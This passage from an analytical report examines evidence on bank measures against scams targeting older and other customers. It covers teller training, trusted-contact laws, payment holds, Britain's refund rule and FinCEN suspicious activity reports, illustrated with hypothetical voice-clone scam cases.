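Removing the largest case from only the trained group is an unfair test of the training, since preventing large losses is part of its purpose. But the result depends heavily on luck. If that customer had gone to an untrained employee who also stopped the payment, the comparison group would have saved about $710 per employee and the trained group about $385.

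The number of cases depends less on any one customer. Trained employees reported more than four times as many suspected incidents as untrained employees. However, the course teaches people to report, so some of the difference may come from trained employees recording incidents that others would have handled informally.

In their published summaries, AARP and Virginia Tech don't explain how they decided who would take the course. If managers picked their keenest employees, or employees volunteered, the trained group might have done better even without the course. And if trained and untrained people worked in the same branch, the untrained ones might have passed difficult cases to their trained colleagues, who would have gotten the credit.

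The evaluation was only partly independent. AARP created the course and ran the pilot with Virginia Tech, and the course's national director, Jilenne Gunther, co-wrote the report. According to Adkins (2020) in *Tough on Crime*, Gunther's co-author Pamela Teaster directed the university's gerontology center, and Tina Savla, another Virginia Tech professor, helped analyze the data.

Random assignment would have answered the main objection. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse* draws on a randomized trial with novice practitioners in health and social care. The design partly resembles BankSafe's, in that one group was trained in how experts use case information to detect financial abuse, while the other continued the task without training. The training moved participants' judgments closer to the experts'. But the trial used case descriptions, so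 it didn't measure whether training saved money. A better test of BankSafe would randomly choose which branches to train first, then compare customers' losses and count the honest customers whom staff delayed.

The pilot is also weak evidence about phone scams. In 70% of the cases where employees saved money, the suspected perpetrator was a family member, and most of the course covers perpetrators who know the victim, according to AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds*. A teller can notice a nephew who comes to the counter with his aunt and answers for her, but a scammer on the phone can send the customer in alone.

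AARP's later estimates of the money BankSafe has saved are much larger, rising from nearly $117 million in 2022 to nearly $300 million in an announcement about its 2024 awards, and then to $400 million. AARP bases the latest figure on self-reported data about customer accounts and on the average losses prevented in the Virginia Tech study. The figure therefore extrapolates from the pilot, and it can grow as more institutions join even if nobody checks what their employees prevent. If the average includes the $500,000 case, the estimate assumes that employees keep preventing losses that large at the same rate.

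Even so, the course is probably worth an hour of a teller's time. If its true benefit were only a tenth of the measured difference, the course would still save customers about $80 per employee in six months.

### What happened when states allowed trusted contacts and holds

*Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, a 2022 working paper by Carlin, Umar and Yi, provides stronger evidence about the state laws. By the end of 2020, 30 states had adopted provisions like those in the Model Act. Because they did so at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had the new powers with changes over the same months in states that didn't.

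Because reports of elder exploitation were rising nationally, Carlin and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that adopted the law with the change over the same period in states without it. If reports rose by 30% in a state after it adopted the law and by 40% in the other states, researchers using this method would conclude that the law had held down the increase, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that it had failed. The method assumes that the two groups of states would have followed similar trends without the law. Carlin and colleagues found no sign of different trends before adoption, and no relation between a state's earlier level of abuse and when it adopted the law.

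They first examined the confidential reports of suspected elder exploitation that financial institutions file with the US Treasury, covering 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020. Relative to the comparison states, reports fell by 9% of the average of 1.3 per county per month in the first year and by 23% in the second. These declines were only 3% and 7% of a standard deviation, which is large because the monthly counts vary widely. Most counties have no reports in a typical month, while a few have dozens.

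Reports of suspected abuse can fall because screening has improved, even if the number of victims hasn't changed. Before the law, a broker who saw an 80-year-old withdraw $40,000 might have reported it because he couldn't ask her family about it. Afterwards, he could call her son, learn that she was paying for a new roof, and decide not to file a report.

To test this explanation, Carlin and colleagues examined local police records of crimes in which the victim lost money. They compared victims aged 65 and over with those aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. A general change in policing or the economy should affect both groups, while the laws mainly protect the older one. Crimes against the older group fell by 3.9% of the average in the first year and 7.2% in the second, and the decline was larger for losses above about $700. A broker's decision not to file a report with the Treasury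 couldn't cause this decline in crimes recorded by police.

The police data have gaps. In 2013 the police agencies that contributed to the database covered only about a third of the US population. Abuse also goes unrecorded if nobody reports it, and a family that learns from a broker that a grandson has been stealing may prefer to settle the matter privately. The fall in recorded crime is therefore good evidence that abuse declined, but weaker evidence of how much. Carlin and colleagues again reported declines in both sets of data when the Journal of Financial Economics published the study in 2023.

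The results apply more to investment advisers than to tellers. Only five of the 30 states extended the powers to all financial institutions. Reports fell more in counties with more advisers per person, and once the researchers took this into account, the number of brokers made no clear difference. Advisers tend to have longer relationships with their clients, so they may recognize an unusual request that a teller meeting the customer for the first time might miss.

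The reports that fell, from banks and securities firms, mostly concern theft by relatives and caregivers. Reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, mostly concern overseas scams, and they did not fall. The powers might still help against scams, since money services businesses generally don't employ the advisers and brokers who received them. But the study offers little direct evidence about scams by strangers using cloned voices.

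It shows that permission can change behavior without a duty or a reward, since the laws don't require anyone to make a call or delay a payout. The threat of a hold may also have more effect than the hold itself. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that firms handle nine out of ten cases by reaching a trusted contact.

### Calling the police from the branch

Under Britain's Banking Protocol, which began in October 2016, staff at banks, building societies, post offices and credit unions learn to recognize customers who may be fraud victims. If they suspect fraud, they call the local police, who can come to the branch and investigate.

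In 2025, branch staff made 12,034 emergency calls under the scheme. According to UK Finance, the calls prevented £58.8 million in losses, an average of about £4,900 per call, and led to 136 arrests. Since the scheme began, staff have made more than 81,000 calls and prevented £433 million in losses.

UK Finance also counted 5,289 scam payments that customers made at branches in 2025, worth £35.8 million. If staff stopped £58.8 million and missed £35.8 million, they stopped about 62% of the money at risk. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 52%, using the £54.7 million in prevented losses reported in Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. The true shares are probably lower, because UK Finance's loss figures cover only transfers, not cash that victims withdrew and gave to a courier. Some customers whom staff stopped may also have paid the scammer later in another way.

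The scheme covers more than phone scams. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The two roofers had followed them to the bank and were waiting outside in a van, where police arrested them. Police can't arrest a scammer at the branch when the scammer is calling from another country.

This may help explain why arrests have become rarer. The first 16,462 calls led to 664 arrests, or one for every 25 calls, according to Action Fraud's *100 million of fraud stopped through bank branch rapid response scheme*. In 2025 there was one arrest for every 88 calls. Staff may also have become more willing to call when they are less sure, which would protect more customers but lead to fewer arrests per call.

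A uniformed officer can help even without making an arrest. The coached victim in Ohio believed the police over the bank, and a customer who thinks a court is about to jail their grandson may do the same. But UK Finance describes scammers who pose as police themselves and ask the victim to join an undercover operation against fraud at a bank branch. A victim who believes this will see the teller as a suspect and take the teller's careful questions as confirmation of the story.

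### Coached customers and payments made at home

In Case A, suppose the "lawyer" tells the grandparent to say the $9,000 is for a used car. A trained teller might ask about the car, suggest a cashier's check and offer to phone the seller. If the grandparent has good answers, the teller has little other evidence of a scam, since people do buy used cars with cash. The bank could still call a trusted contact if it has one and the law allows it. Otherwise the grandparent can leave with the money or try another bank.

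Splitting the withdrawal would also make it less noticeable, since three withdrawals of $3,000 at different branches might each seem ordinary to the teller. Some employees in the BankSafe pilot wrote their suspicions in the customer's account notes, where colleagues at other branches could read them. Such notes help only within one bank, and only if the first teller suspects something.

In Case B there is no teller. The parent uses a banking app while the supposed kidnapper listens, so a bank has to put any question or delay into the payment itself. Most scam payments in Britain now happen this way:

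| How the victim paid in 2025 | Scam payments | Share of payments | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile banking | 410,417 | 79% | £301.8 million |
| Internet banking | 100,083 | 19% | £218.5 million |
| Branch | 5,289 | 1% | £35.8 million |
| Telephone banking | 3,644 | 1% | £20.3 million |

UK Finance's figures cover all authorized payment scams, including the many small purchase scams that don't involve phone calls. The average scam payment made at a branch was about £6,800, six times the average for all channels, so each conversation at a counter protects more money. But scam payments at branches fell by about 40% between 2020 and 2025, while those made through mobile banking more than tripled. Which? reported that efforts to extend the Banking Protocol to other channels, including telephone banking, appeared to have stalled.

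Bank branches may still matter more to older Americans. In a 2016 AARP survey, over 80% of adults over 50 said they banked at physical branches, though the survey is now ten years old. Scammers who know their victim can use a banking app may now prefer to keep them away from the branch.

Training and laws designed for older people also do little for the finance clerk in Case C. The clerk may be 35, and the account belongs to a company. The closest thing to a trusted contact is the director whose voice the scammer has cloned. Bank staff could call the director, but they would need to use a number already in the company's file, because the clerk's number for the director may have come from the scammer.

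### What staff can add to a search for linked victims

A teller working alone can rarely tell that several victims were defrauded by the same gang. If a gang defrauds 20 grandparents in 20 towns, each teller meets only one of them. Two customers at the same branch might tell the same story in one week, or an employee might recognize a courier waiting outside, but neither is likely when the gang calls people across the country. The bank's computers can compare thousands of customers, but in Case A they record only an ordinary cash withdrawal.

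Once the customer tells the truth, staff can ask for what those records lack, including where the courier was due and details that help link victims, such as the callback number and the supposed lawyer's name. A free-text note is enough to warn the next branch, but a system can compare cases more reliably if staff enter each detail in its own field. The bank can also include the details in its report to the Treasury.

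British police also tell banks about customers who may be especially susceptible to fraud, through a scheme called Vulnerable Victims Notification. Banks received 741 notices in 2025, and 32 of 45 police forces took part. Gangs often return to people who have already paid, so a notice can prepare staff for the customer's next visit, but it doesn't reveal whether the same gang is calling someone else.

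Police can have a better chance of catching the gang when bank staff interrupt a scam than when it succeeds. Most victims report the scam after the money has gone, when the courier has left and the gang may have stopped using its phone number. In the Ohio case, the scammer was still on the line. In Case A, the courier would still be expecting an envelope, so if the branch called the police quickly, officers could have time to wait at the grandparent's door.

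## Delaying payments and paying for losses

A bank can correctly flag a payment as a scam and still fail to stop it. In Case B, the banking app may warn the parent that the transfer looks suspicious, but the parent has just heard what sounds like their daughter crying, and a man is telling them to hurry. He may already have said that the app shows this warning to everyone. The parent taps "continue", and the bank sends the money.

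In Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. But some victims listen when someone intervenes during the scam, and the police estimate that they and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses this way. That is more than the S$97.7 million they froze after victims had paid, although the estimate assumes that the people they intervened with would otherwise have sent the money.

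### Warnings, holds, refusals and recalls

A bank that suspects a scam can respond in four ways, which leave very different amounts of time for checking.

| Response | What the bank does | Time for checking | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Shows a message and lets the customer decide | Seconds or minutes | The customer believes the caller |
| Payment hold | Keeps the money while it investigates | Hours or days | The customer insists, and the bank finds no proof |
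| Refusal | Declines to make the payment | No deadline, since the money stays put | The customer pays through another bank |
| Recall | Asks the receiving bank to send the money back | Until the gang moves the money | The account is already empty |

Recalling payments recovers little of the money. In Britain, sending banks got back 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund, and recovered at least some money in 28% of those claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). "APP" stands for authorised push payment, the British term for a transfer that the customer makes.

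A hold can allow a later complaint to protect a gang's first victims, which neither a warning nor a recall can do. In the earlier timing example, eight victims pay into one mule account, an hour apart, and other banks see a warning about it at hour 4.5. Without holds, banks can stop only the last three payments. If every bank held its payment for two hours, the payments from hours 3 and 4 would still be waiting when the warning arrived, so banks could stop five. A five-hour hold would let them stop all eight.

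Choosing which payments to hold is difficult. The hypothetical fraud model from the same section flagged 70% of scams, so holding the payments it flags for five hours would save six or seven of the eight victims on average. It would also delay about 50,000 honest payments a day. A gang that notices the money isn't arriving can phone its victims again with new instructions.

### What warnings and name checks achieve

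Warnings have the same problem with false alarms. If a bank showed a warning every time that model flagged a payment, nearly all the customers who saw it would be making legitimate payments. They would learn to click past it, and the few who were being scammed might do the same.

British banks told Frontier Economics that in high-risk cases their specialist teams often had to talk to the customer directly, which they called "breaking the spell". Some also described moving from simple thresholds based on the payment amount to responses that also depend on the type of scam and the customer's risk.

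The field evidence doesn't isolate the effect of a warning. One British payment company introduced new fraud models, holds, checks on incoming money, clearer name-check messages, more warning screens and customer education. Its losses were about 50% lower than forecast, even though it was handling many more payments. But the forecast was the company's own, and any of the six changes could have produced most of the difference.

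Singapore has tried using simulated calls to prepare people for scams. From March to August 2026, about 5,000 people took part in an exercise in which automated callers imitated fraudsters who pose as officials, using scripts based on real scams. The police have reported the number of participants but not whether they later resisted real scams better than other people.

Name checks give the customer a fact instead of general advice. In Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, the customer enters the recipient's name and account number, and the app shows whether the name matches the one on the account. Britain's largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, and it soon covered about 90% of transfers on the country's two main domestic systems. Customers still lost £460 million to authorized payment scams in 2023, so many scams succeed despite the check, though losses might have been higher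 without it.

Voice-clone scammers can get past a name check. The man in Case B can give the parent the mule's real name and say that the mule is an associate. The app then shows a match, which may reassure the parent, much as a verified phone number can. The check is more useful when the scammer claims that the account belongs to someone the victim knows. If the caller in Case C said that the clerk was paying a regular supplier, a mismatch would expose the lie. But the account is abroad, and the clerk's bank may be unable to check the name on it.

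### Legal powers to delay a payment

Britain has the most detailed power to hold transfers. Since October 30, 2024, banks and other payment companies have been able to delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after the customer orders it. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions:

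- The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has committed fraud or been dishonest. An unusual payment justifies questions, but not a hold by itself.
- It must establish these grounds by the end of the next business day.
- It can use the delay only to contact the customer, the police, the receiving bank or another relevant party, and must release the payment as soon as they have settled the matter.
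- It must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, unless the law forbids this or it comes to suspect the customer.
- It must cover any interest and late fees that the delay causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

If a customer orders a payment on a Friday, the bank has until the end of Monday to establish its grounds for the hold and can keep the money until the end of Thursday, barring public holidays. This gives the parent in Case B ample time to reach their daughter. The parent can also tell the man on the phone that the decision is now the bank's.

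The power covers only sterling payments within the United Kingdom, so it would not apply to the clerk's wire abroad in Case C. Larger companies can also agree with their bank to opt out. Separately, a receiving bank can hold incoming money if releasing it would break money-laundering law.

The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record the grounds for each delay, its length and whether the payment went ahead. It doesn't require them to publish this information, which would show how often banks delay payments and how many of those payments are legitimate.

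Singapore has gone further by letting the police override a victim who insists on paying. Since July 1, 2025, an officer can order banks to restrict a person's accounts if the officer reasonably believes the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money to hand over, or borrow for a scammer's benefit (Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025). An order lasts up to 30 days (MustShareNews' *Police can now restrict bank accounts of likely scam victims*), and the police can extend it five times. They use it as a last resort, when attempts to convince the person have failed (Xinhua's *Singapore's new anti-scam law empowers police to restrict suspected victims' bank access*, 2025).

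The police had issued only 12 orders by February 15, 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk. Two others ended when they reached the limit on extensions, which suggests that some victims keep believing a scammer for months. Ten of the 12 people asked for access to money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. The orders are broad because, according to the banks, finer restrictions such as a limit on transfers would require major changes to their systems.

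An order that depends on a police officer's assessment may come too late for a kidnapping hoax that lasts an hour. For faster cases, Singapore's main retail banks have begun since October 2025 to automatically hold for 24 hours, or reject, digital payments that would take more than half the money in a large account within a day.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the British power. Banks there can refuse a wire or delay a payment under their contracts with customers, and some states let banks hold transactions that may involve elder abuse. In the euro area, banks must complete an instant transfer within ten seconds, which leaves time for software to score the payment but not for a phone call. Since October 2025, they must also offer a name check before a transfer in euros.

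### Who bears the loss

Under most refund laws, a customer's right to a refund depends on who made the payment. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss when someone else makes an electronic transfer without permission. The limit is $50 if the customer reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft, and it rises if the customer reports later. The protection also applies if a scammer tricks the customer into revealing a password and then uses it. But if the scammer persuades the customer to press "send", the customer has authorized the payment and has no right to a refund under the act. Bank wires fall under separate commercial law, which also generally leaves the sender to bear the loss from an authorized payment.

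The table applies five sets of rules to Case B, assuming an ordinary domestic transfer.

| Place | Rule | Who bears the parent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refunds for unauthorized electronic transfers | The parent, unless the bank chooses to pay |
| United Kingdom | Refunds for most domestic authorized payment scams | The sending and receiving banks, half each |
| Singapore | Bank or carrier pays for some phishing losses if it failed a set duty | The parent |
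| Australia | Duties on banks, carriers and platforms, with compensation for breaches | Depends on whether a company broke a duty |
| European Union | Planned refunds when a scammer poses as the customer's bank | The parent |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, assigns losses in a fixed order. The bank pays if it failed one of its duties, such as sending alerts about transactions. If the bank met its duties but the carrier failed to filter scam texts, the carrier pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers phishing, where a victim enters their bank details on a fake website and the scammer uses them, so it excludes a transfer that a parent makes themselves after a voice-clone call.

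Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires companies to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams or face large fines. The duties apply to an industry once the government designates it, and the government named banks, phone carriers and some digital platforms as the first candidates. A victim doesn't get an automatic refund and has to show that a company failed to meet its duties. That could be hard for a parent who can't see what the carrier or the receiving bank knew.

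EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on new payment rules, which will apply after a transition period. Banks will have to refund customers who were deceived by a scammer posing as their bank. This refund rule doesn't cover losses to a caller who poses as a daughter or a company director. Platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up may have to repay the banks.

### How Britain's refund rule works

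In mid-2026, Britain was still the only country that required refunds for authorized payment scams, as Seers reported for Reuters. Its rule took effect on October 7, 2024. It covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money within the country by Faster Payments or CHAPS, a system for large transfers. The customer's bank must normally pay the refund within five business days and can then recover half from the receiving bank.

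Banks must refund up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, and disputes with genuine sellers. A bank can also reject a claim if the customer took too little care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning. It can't reject a claim for this reason or deduct the £100 if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

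The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the rule, reports that customers had made about 438,300 claims by the end of March 2026, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks had refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. They decided 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had taken too little care.

The 88% figure leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible. Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned to evaluate the rule, included many of these losses and found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it. The share ranged from 21% to 94% across companies, partly because they record claims differently. In the regulator's survey of victims, over a third said they had received no refund, and around half of those hadn't tried to get one.

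### Does liability make banks catch more scams?

A bank has less reason to spend money preventing losses it doesn't bear. This problem used to be worst at the bank holding the mule account, which could often see the money arrive and leave but generally paid nothing when the victim lost out. That bank now owes half of each qualifying refund, so closing mule accounts saves it money.

Splitting refunds between the sending and receiving banks also weakens each bank's incentive to prevent scams. Suppose a receiving bank could spend £1 million on software that prevents £1.5 million in losses. The spending would be worthwhile for society, but the bank would save at most £750,000 in refunds. It would buy the software if it bore the whole loss, but the sending bank would then have less reason to check its own customers' payments.

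Banks' behavior fits the argument. The five companies that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut. Companies that had rarely refunded customers before the rule were the most likely to describe major new investment. One told Frontier Economics that the rule led to a review by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment".

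Critics of mandatory refunds reply that customers will take less care. There is little sign of this so far, but the evidence is weak. Only 24% of British consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and a refund can't make people careless if they haven't heard of it. The low number of rejected claims is also poor evidence, since banks say that the exception for careless customers is hard to use. The objection seems least convincing for kidnapping hoaxes, because a parent who thinks a child is in danger would probably pay whether or not they expected a refund.

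Criminals could also invent scams by sending money to an accomplice and then claiming it back. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. The true share could be higher, because a few companies suspect an increase they can't prove.

The cost to honest customers is the least certain. Frontier Economics found that banks had added friction mainly to riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that use of Faster Payments kept growing. But people may keep using a payment system even if it sometimes delays their rent. Frontier's evaluation leaves out the cost of this friction, which the regulator had forecast at £6 million to £25 million a year. The evaluation's main estimate is that annual fraud fell by £73 million while payment companies took on £44 million to £56 million in new costs, a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Subtracting the forecast cost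 of friction would change this to between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million.

Banks object most strongly to paying for scams that begin elsewhere. UK Finance, their trade association, points out that only the banking sector refunds victims. In the first half of 2026, scams that began on phone networks made up 16% of cases but 33% of losses, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). That works out at roughly £4,700 per case, compared with £1,300 for cases that began on online platforms. The refund rule doesn't require British carriers to share these costs, so it gives them no financial reason to stop the calls.

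Banks have an interest in this argument, but it is partly sound. A carrier should pay for failures within its control. It could reasonably share the loss if it vouched for a spoofed number without checking, or ignored repeated complaints about a customer. Charging the carrier in Case A would make less sense, because it connected one ordinary call from a properly rented number.

### What the British figures can and cannot show

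Frontier Economics found that monthly losses through Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023. This seems to conflict with UK Finance's report that losses to authorized payment scams rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, and by 22% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

Much of the difference comes from when each source counts a scam. Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take well over a year to realize what has happened, so many claims closed in 2025 could concern payments made before the rule took effect. The trends are similar when investment scams are excluded and both datasets are arranged by claim date. UK Finance also includes international payments and larger companies.

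Late claims are a less convincing explanation for the increase in 2026. The number of cases rose by 25%, and about 69% of all cases were purchase scams, which victims tend to discover when the goods don't arrive. Frontier Economics also found that the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in small amounts. Its data end that September, so they can't show whether the fall in losses lasted.

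They also can't show how much of the fall the rule caused, because every bank came under it on the same day. That leaves no unaffected group for comparison, unlike in the study of US state laws on elder abuse. The worst companies improved more, which suggests the rule had an effect, but companies with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next by chance. Name checks also spread to more companies in October 2023 and October 2024. Frontier Economics considers the effect of this small because the largest banks already had the checks, but the companies that added them may include some of those that improved most.

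Some of the fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rule excludes. Losses on these payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, and if scams that victims hadn't yet reported fell as much as reported ones, the rule's net effect would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain a year. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule probably has a net benefit, because fraud might have grown without it.

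The trend most relevant to voice-clone scams began before the October 2024 rule. According to Payment Expert (2026), a category that includes impersonation, fake invoices and fraud by people posing as chief executives fell from more than half of losses in 2020 to under a quarter. The rule can't explain the part of that decline that came before banks began preparing for it. None of these figures separates cloned voices from other deceptions.

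### When the victim pays in cash

In Case A, the bank can warn the grandparent or refuse to hand over the $9,000, but once the courier has the cash, there is no payment to hold or recall. Refund rules don't help either, because the US act protects against unauthorized electronic transfers and the British rule covers only transfers between accounts. The grandparent bears the loss in both countries unless the police find the money or the bank pays voluntarily.

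Police in Singapore can issue a restriction order when a victim plans to withdraw cash for a scammer. But someone has to notice the danger first, which is hard when the scammer has coached the victim.

Tighter controls on transfers could lead to more scams in which victims hand over money or valuables in person. The Singapore police report that fraudsters posing as officials continue to have victims hand over cash, gold and luxury watches, or give a courier their bank card and reveal the PIN. A bank that must refund transfers but not withdrawals also has a stronger financial reason to prevent fraud through its app than at its counter. If a refund rule covered cash, however, banks would need to confirm that the customer had given the money to a criminal, which would be difficult because a cash handover leaves almost no record.

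## Suspicious activity reports

A US bank that suspects a scam may have to file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury, whether or not the bank stopped the payment. FinCEN keeps the reports from all institutions in one database, so an investigator may find two victims there who used different banks and don't know each other. Filing a SAR doesn't stop a payment or recover money.

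### How a report gets from the bank to an investigator

In Case A, suppose the grandparent withdraws the $9,000 on March 2, and their daughter phones the bank the next day to say it was a scam. A report would go through four stages:

1. The daughter's call creates an alert in the bank's fraud department. Other alerts come from tellers or from software that monitors transactions.
2. An analyst goes through the account's history, talks to the customer and the teller, and decides whether the bank has to file. It generally must if the transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime. For money transmitters and similar businesses, the threshold is $2,000. Attempts count too, so the bank might also have to report a withdrawal that the teller prevented.
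3. The bank fills in fields for the people, accounts, dates and amounts, describes what happened in free text, and sends the report to FinCEN. It has 30 days from the day it learned the facts, which here means until April 2. If it has no suspect to name, it can take 60 days, until May 2. That is likely in Case A, because the courier gave no name.
4. The report goes into FinCEN's database, where investigators can search for it.

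The deadlines come from answers that FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators published in October 2025. Banks must also file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and the $9,000 in Case A falls just short of that. According to the same answers, an amount near $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a SAR. But deliberately splitting cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 report is a crime. A coached victim who withdraws $15,000 in three visits could appear to be doing this, and the bank might report the victim as the suspect.

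The bank must not tell the customer, or anyone else without a legal right to know, that it has filed a SAR. According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), the secrecy covers the report's existence but not the facts behind it. Staff can still ask what a payment is for, warn the customer about a type of fraud, or explain that suspected fraud caused a delay.

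Most alerts never become reports. The banks surveyed in *Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. In 2024 the group estimated that a SAR takes an average of 21.41 hours of work, ten times FinCEN's own estimate, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The group wants lighter rules, so it has an interest in a high figure, but FinCEN's estimate does leave out the work of sorting through alerts.

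### Fraud alerts, SARs and reports to adult protective services

People often speak of a bank "reporting" a scam without saying to whom. The recipient matters a great deal to the victim.

| | Fraud alert | SAR | Report to adult protective services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The bank's fraud staff, and sometimes another bank | FinCEN, and through it investigators | A state or local agency |
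| When | Often before the money leaves | Up to 30 or 60 days after the bank learns the facts | Depends on state law and the bank |
| What can follow | The bank holds or refuses the payment | Investigators find a suspect or a link to other cases | A caseworker visits the customer or calls the police |

A New York State Police case shows the third route. A son had taken nearly $100,000 in cash from his elderly mother's home, promising to invest it for her, and put it into his own account. His bank contacted adult protective services, which referred the case to local police, who interviewed the mother (FinCEN). A caseworker can do a lot about a son who visits every week, but can mainly help victims of a gang in another country avoid the next call.

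FinCEN has a faster way to recover money, the Rapid Response Program, which is separate from the SAR. Through it, FinCEN works with police and asks its counterparts abroad to freeze stolen funds. Victims and their banks reported over $362.6 million to the program in the 2025 fiscal year. Foreign partners froze half of that, and victims got $95.5 million back, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The frozen money included $91 million from business email compromise and $18.6 million from phone scams. The clerk in Case C, whose $400,000 went abroad, has a far better chance of recovering it through this program than through a SAR.

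### What the $27 billion in elder-exploitation reports measures

FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation* is the largest published analysis of SARs about older victims. It covers 155,415 reports, received between June 15, 2022 and June 15, 2023, in which the filer used FinCEN's search term for elder financial exploitation or ticked the matching box on the form. The reports described more than $27 billion in suspicious activity. About 80% concerned scams by strangers, and the rest theft by someone the victim knew, most often an adult child.

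The $27 billion includes attempts that failed and can count the same money several times, so it doesn't measure what older people lost. Suppose a victim wires $50,000 to a mule account and the bank stops a second wire of $30,000. The victim's bank reports $80,000 in suspicious activity. The mule's bank sees $50,000 come in and $50,000 go out, and reports $100,000. The two reports add up to $180,000, though the victim lost $50,000. If the first bank later files an amended report, the total may rise to $260,000. FinCEN also warns of typing errors and of reports that cover whole networks of suspects. Because FinCEN selected reports by filing date, some describe events from earlier years.

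AARP estimated in 2023 that older Americans lose about $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation. That is close to FinCEN's total, but probably by coincidence, because FinCEN's figure adds up what banks found suspicious and AARP's estimates what victims lost.

FinCEN read some of the reports by hand to find out what kinds of scams they described. Consumer Finance Monitor gives the shares:

| Kind of scam in the reports read by hand | Share |
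|---|---|
| Account takeover | 22% |
| Tech support | 10% |
| Romance | 9% |
| Impersonation | 8% |
| 41 other kinds | 28% |
| Not identified | 23% |

FinCEN's glossary defines impersonation as posing as a government agency, a business or a bank, so the 8% doesn't measure the share that resembles voice-clone scams. The glossary has a separate entry for "person in need" scams, where the caller poses as a relative in trouble. The fake grandson scam in Case A therefore probably belongs among the 41 other kinds. It may instead be among the unidentified scams, because a bank that knows only that its customer sent money to a stranger doesn't know what story the stranger told.

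The sample also seems to have been small. FinCEN gives the average amount in theft reports as $98,863, or $70,695 without two large reports, one of over $3 million and one of over $2 million. For those two to change the average that much, there must have been only about 170 to 240 theft reports. Thefts made up about a fifth of the reports FinCEN reviewed, so the whole sample was probably around a thousand reports, and the 8% may represent fewer than a hundred.

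The reports also reflect how readily each bank files them. Two banks filed a third of the reports, while 4,472 institutions filed at least one. A gang will leave more traces in the database if its victims happen to use a bank that files readily.

Some details in the reports fit voice-clone scams. Banks described victims at the counter who were nervous, gave shifting reasons for the payment, and may have been on the phone with someone directing them. FinCEN also found that criminals favor payment methods that avoid bank staff, such as payment apps and cash machines.

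A 2019 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, drew on reports from 2013 to 2017, including a sample of 1,051. Money transmitters and similar businesses filed 58% of the reports in that period, compared with 15% in FinCEN's later analysis, where banks filed 72%. Losses averaged $34,200 in the earlier study and were larger for theft than for scams, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. In FinCEN's analysis, scams involved larger sums than theft, averaging $129,483. The two averages aren't comparable, because the first measures losses and the second measures suspicious activity. The median for scams in FinCEN's data was $33,499, so a minority of very large cases pulls the average up.

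Newer figures are less detailed. From June 2023 to January 2024, FinCEN received an average of 15,993 elder-exploitation reports a month, 23% more than in the year it analyzed. In September 2026, it linked nearly $13 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams run from overseas scam centers (FinCEN), but that analysis isn't specific to older people or phone calls.

### The deepfake search term

FinCEN sometimes asks banks to include a particular term in their reports so that investigators can find all the reports on one subject. In November 2024 it issued an alert about deepfakes, realistic fake media made with AI, and asked banks to include "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in related reports (FinCEN (2024)).

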